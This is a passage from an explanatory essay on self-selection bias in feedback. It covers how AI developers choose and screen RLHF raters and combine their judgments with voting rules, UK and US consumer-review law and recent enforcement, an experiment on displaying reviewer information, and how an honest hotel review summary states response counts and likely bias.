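In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three jobs that developers give raters, often without deciding which they intend. Raters can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply *evidence* about facts or a community's attitudes. Or they can have *authority* to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. The table is based on his recommendations and examples.

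| Role | Who should be in the pool | What to do with disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who can predict what the designers would choose | Treat it as error | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Usually treat it as error | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about attitudes | A cross-section of the community | Keep the percentages | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? |
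| Authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair rule | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

Raters who apply the designers' judgment on their behalf need to represent only the designers. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their criteria for choosing raters was agreement with the researchers at least 75% of the time.

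Screening raters for agreement with the designers can greatly change the pool. Suppose applicants are evenly divided on a controversial question. If 90% of those who share the designers' view pass the screening and 30% of the others do, 75% of the raters hired will share that view. Such screening is reasonable if the developer wants a model that follows company policy, but the developer couldn't honestly say that the model reflects what the public wants. Coyne warns that such a claim can make the designers appear less responsible for harmful answers, although they kept most of the control.

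For factual questions, knowledge matters more than representativeness. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of judging a dose correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%, and adding more badly informed raters makes the result worse. Members of a minority may be the best judges of some facts, such as whether an answer would harm their group. Coyne therefore recommends a diverse pool for these questions rather than a proportional one, for much the same reason that a small random survey would probably miss the fire engine problem.

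A developer who wants to know a community's attitudes needs a proportional sample, and should keep the percentages rather than reduce them to a majority verdict. Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how well raters agree, which makes sense for drug doses but not for attitudes, where disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

Authority has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that it probably requires the developer's consent as well as a random or representative group. A developer that overrules the group whenever it gives an unwelcome answer is using the raters to extend its own judgment. By this standard, users who volunteer a thumbs-up have no authority over how the chatbot treats everyone else, though their clicks may be evidence of what some users like.

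Giving raters authority also has drawbacks. It can make it unclear who is responsible when the model does harm, and Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate claim to decide matters such as tone themselves. He recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately, from raters suited to judging it. The developer must still decide how much each quality counts when two conflict, which again raises the question of whose judgment to use.

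### Choosing a voting rule

After choosing the raters, a developer has to combine their judgments. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use *social choice theory*, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons is already using a voting rule, roughly the Borda count described earlier, perhaps without realising it.

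Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately. One of their proposals is to have several people rank the same answers, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule and train the model on the result. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so developers have to decide which condition to give up.

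Coyne shares the worry that training can erase minority preferences, but he argues that a better voting rule is not enough, because some of the damage happens earlier, when developers select and instruct the raters. If a developer has already screened out the people who disagree, no rule can count their votes. The two proposals are compatible, since Coyne's distinctions help a developer decide whether raters should settle a question, and social choice theory helps with how to settle it. Neither removes self-selection, because even the best voting rule gives only the volunteers' choice when the raters are volunteers.

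### UK rules on review summaries

Consumer law gives review sites less freedom in presenting reviews than AI developers have in choosing raters. Since 6 April 2025, the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned businesses from publishing reviews, or "consumer review information", in a misleading way. The second term covers any information derived from or influenced by reviews, which is broad enough to include an AI summary. The Act's examples of misleading publication include withholding negative reviews while publishing positive ones, and giving one kind more prominence than the other.

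The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the ban. Its guidance, *Fake reviews* (2025), lists star ratings, rankings and "overall summaries" as review information. The guidance also names AI-generated summaries among the things a site must correct after finding fake reviews, so deleting a fake review is not enough if the summary still repeats its praise.

Under the same guidance, a hotel can email its customers generally to ask for reviews, but inviting only the satisfied ones counts as cherry-picking. A shorter guide for review sites, *Reviews* (2025), tells them to explain how they collected and checked their reviews.

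These rules protect the accurate reporting of reviewers' opinions, which may not represent those of all customers. The ban does not require sites to estimate what customers who left no review thought. If the first hotel deleted its 20 one-star reviews, its average would rise from 3.5 to 4.8, slightly closer to the 4.2 that all guests would have given. But the Act gives withholding negative reviews as an example of misleading publication.

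A site that published a weighted estimate for all guests might also give each unhappy review less weight than a happy one. The guidance does not discuss this case. The site could reduce the risk of misleading people by showing the unweighted reviewer figures next to the estimate and explaining the weights.

### Enforcement in the UK and the US

In March 2026, the CMA opened investigations into five companies, whose suspected practices it describes in *Fake and misleading reviews*. Autotrader may have left out one-star reviews moderated by the review company Feefo, which is also under investigation, and excluded them from its star ratings. The funeral company Dignity may have asked staff to write positive reviews, and Pasta Evangelists may have offered undisclosed discounts for five-star ones.

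The fifth case is the most relevant to summaries because it concerns how a company calculates an aggregate rating, which can be inflated even if every review is genuine. The CMA's *Just Eat* (2026) says the regulator is examining whether the food delivery company's rating system inflated the stars of some restaurants and grocers.

The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court. It had reached no conclusions when it opened the cases, and they were still in progress in October, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). None of the five cases is about an AI summary, so the CMA has not yet shown how it would apply the ban to one. In a November statement about Meta's AI agent Muse, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to AI products as it does to any other product.

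The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect in October 2024, bans specific practices, including buying and selling fake reviews and posting insiders' reviews without disclosing the connection. Section 465.7 also prohibits a business from falsely implying that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received when it has suppressed negative ones.

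The US rule has no equivalent of the UK's broad category of information derived from reviews, so the UK ban more clearly covers an AI summary that misrepresents genuine reviews. The FTC could still challenge such a summary under the general US ban on deceptive practices.

US enforcement has also been limited. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC sent letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, its first public enforcement under the rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to say how they would comply. Some recipients had paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, according to the law firm KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). Violations can carry penalties of up to $53,088 each, but the letters are not findings that anyone broke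 the law.

### Showing readers who the reviewers are

A site can follow all these rules and still give readers the wrong impression of its customers. Zhu and colleagues tested whether more information about the reviews would make people think about self-selection. They asked 136 people who had booked hotels online to choose their three favourites from nine similarly priced London hotels, using real Tripadvisor reviews.

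Half of the participants saw an ordinary bar chart of star ratings. The other half also saw a pie chart under each bar, which they could switch to show the reviewers' experience, how positive or negative their language was, or the subjects they mentioned. The researchers deliberately gave no warning about bias.

Participants who saw the pie charts showed significantly more awareness on all five questions that measured it. When describing how they chose, about 56% said they considered positive and negative reviews together, compared with 29% of the other group. Only 13% said they relied on the overall spread of stars, compared with 48%.

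The evidence that the pie charts led to better choices is weak. Participants who saw them chose fewer hotels with J-shaped ratings, which the researchers associate with self-selection, but the paper reports no significance test for the difference. A hotel can also have J-shaped ratings because guests really do love or hate it. Nobody knew which hotels the participants would have enjoyed, so the experiment couldn't show whether avoiding hotels with J-shaped ratings was a mistake.

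The pie charts also left out guests who wrote nothing. A reader could learn that most one-star reviewers were new to the site, but not that 94% of guests had never posted. Stating the response rate would fill that gap, though this experiment did not test that.

### Three summaries of the same hotel

The first hotel's 59 reviews could lead to any of these summaries:

| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
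| Misleading | "Guests are divided about this hotel, and about a third were unhappy with their stay." |
| Accurate about reviewers | "Of 1,000 guests this season, 59 posted a review. Of those, 35 were satisfied, 4 were indifferent and 20 were unhappy. We don't know what the other 941 thought." |
| Estimate for all guests | "We estimate that between 5% and 20% of our 1,000 guests were unhappy. This is based on 59 reviews, 20 of them unhappy, and assumes that unhappy guests were two to ten times as likely as others to post one." |

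The estimate allows for different review rates. If unhappy guests are *k* times as likely to post as the rest, each of the other 39 reviews represents *k* times as many guests as an unhappy one. The estimated share of unhappy guests is therefore

20 / (20 + 39*k*).

The estimated share of guests who were unhappy is 20% if *k* is 2 and 5% if *k* is 10. The hotel needs a reason to think that *k* is above 1, because dissatisfied buyers on eBay seem to have kept quiet. If unhappy guests were half as likely to post as happy ones, 51% of all guests would have been unhappy.

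The hotel could replace most of this guesswork by phoning 100 of the 941 silent guests, chosen at random. If all of them answered honestly and nine were unhappy, it could estimate that about 85 of the 941 were unhappy. Adding the 20 unhappy reviewers gives 105 of 1,000, or 10.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 16%.

### What a summary should state

Each fact missing from the misleading version would help a reader avoid a particular mistake. A reader who knows who responded won't mistake the reviewers' opinions for those of all guests. The number of people who could have responded lets the reader work out the worst-case range, and the likely direction of the bias, with the evidence for it, helps narrow that range. If the aggregator weighted the answers, the reader needs the original figure and an explanation of the weights to judge how much of the result comes from the correction.

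The table applies these items to the hotel, an invented consultation and an invented chatbot.

| | Hotel reviews | Street consultation | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | 59 guests who chose to post | 600 residents, 400 of them using one campaign's letter | 300 paid raters in two countries, screened for agreement with company policy |
| How many could have | 1,000 guests | 10,000 residents; commuters not invited | Two million users, none of them invited |
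| Likely direction of bias | Too negative, according to calls to silent guests | Too much opposition, because the campaign opposed the closure | Towards the company's own views, because of the screening |
| Weighting | None | None; campaign letters reported separately | Equal weight for each rater |

When a summary describes who responded, it should mention any payments or discounts they were offered, since these affect both who takes part and what they write. If a language model wrote the summary, readers also need to know how many of the responses the model received and how the software picked them.

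Most of this can go on a linked page, but the basic counts should appear in the summary, where people will see them. Ordinary software can insert the counts so that the language model can't replace them with "some" or "many". For the hotel, one line is enough: "59 of 1,000 guests posted reviews, and 20 of the 59 were unhappy."
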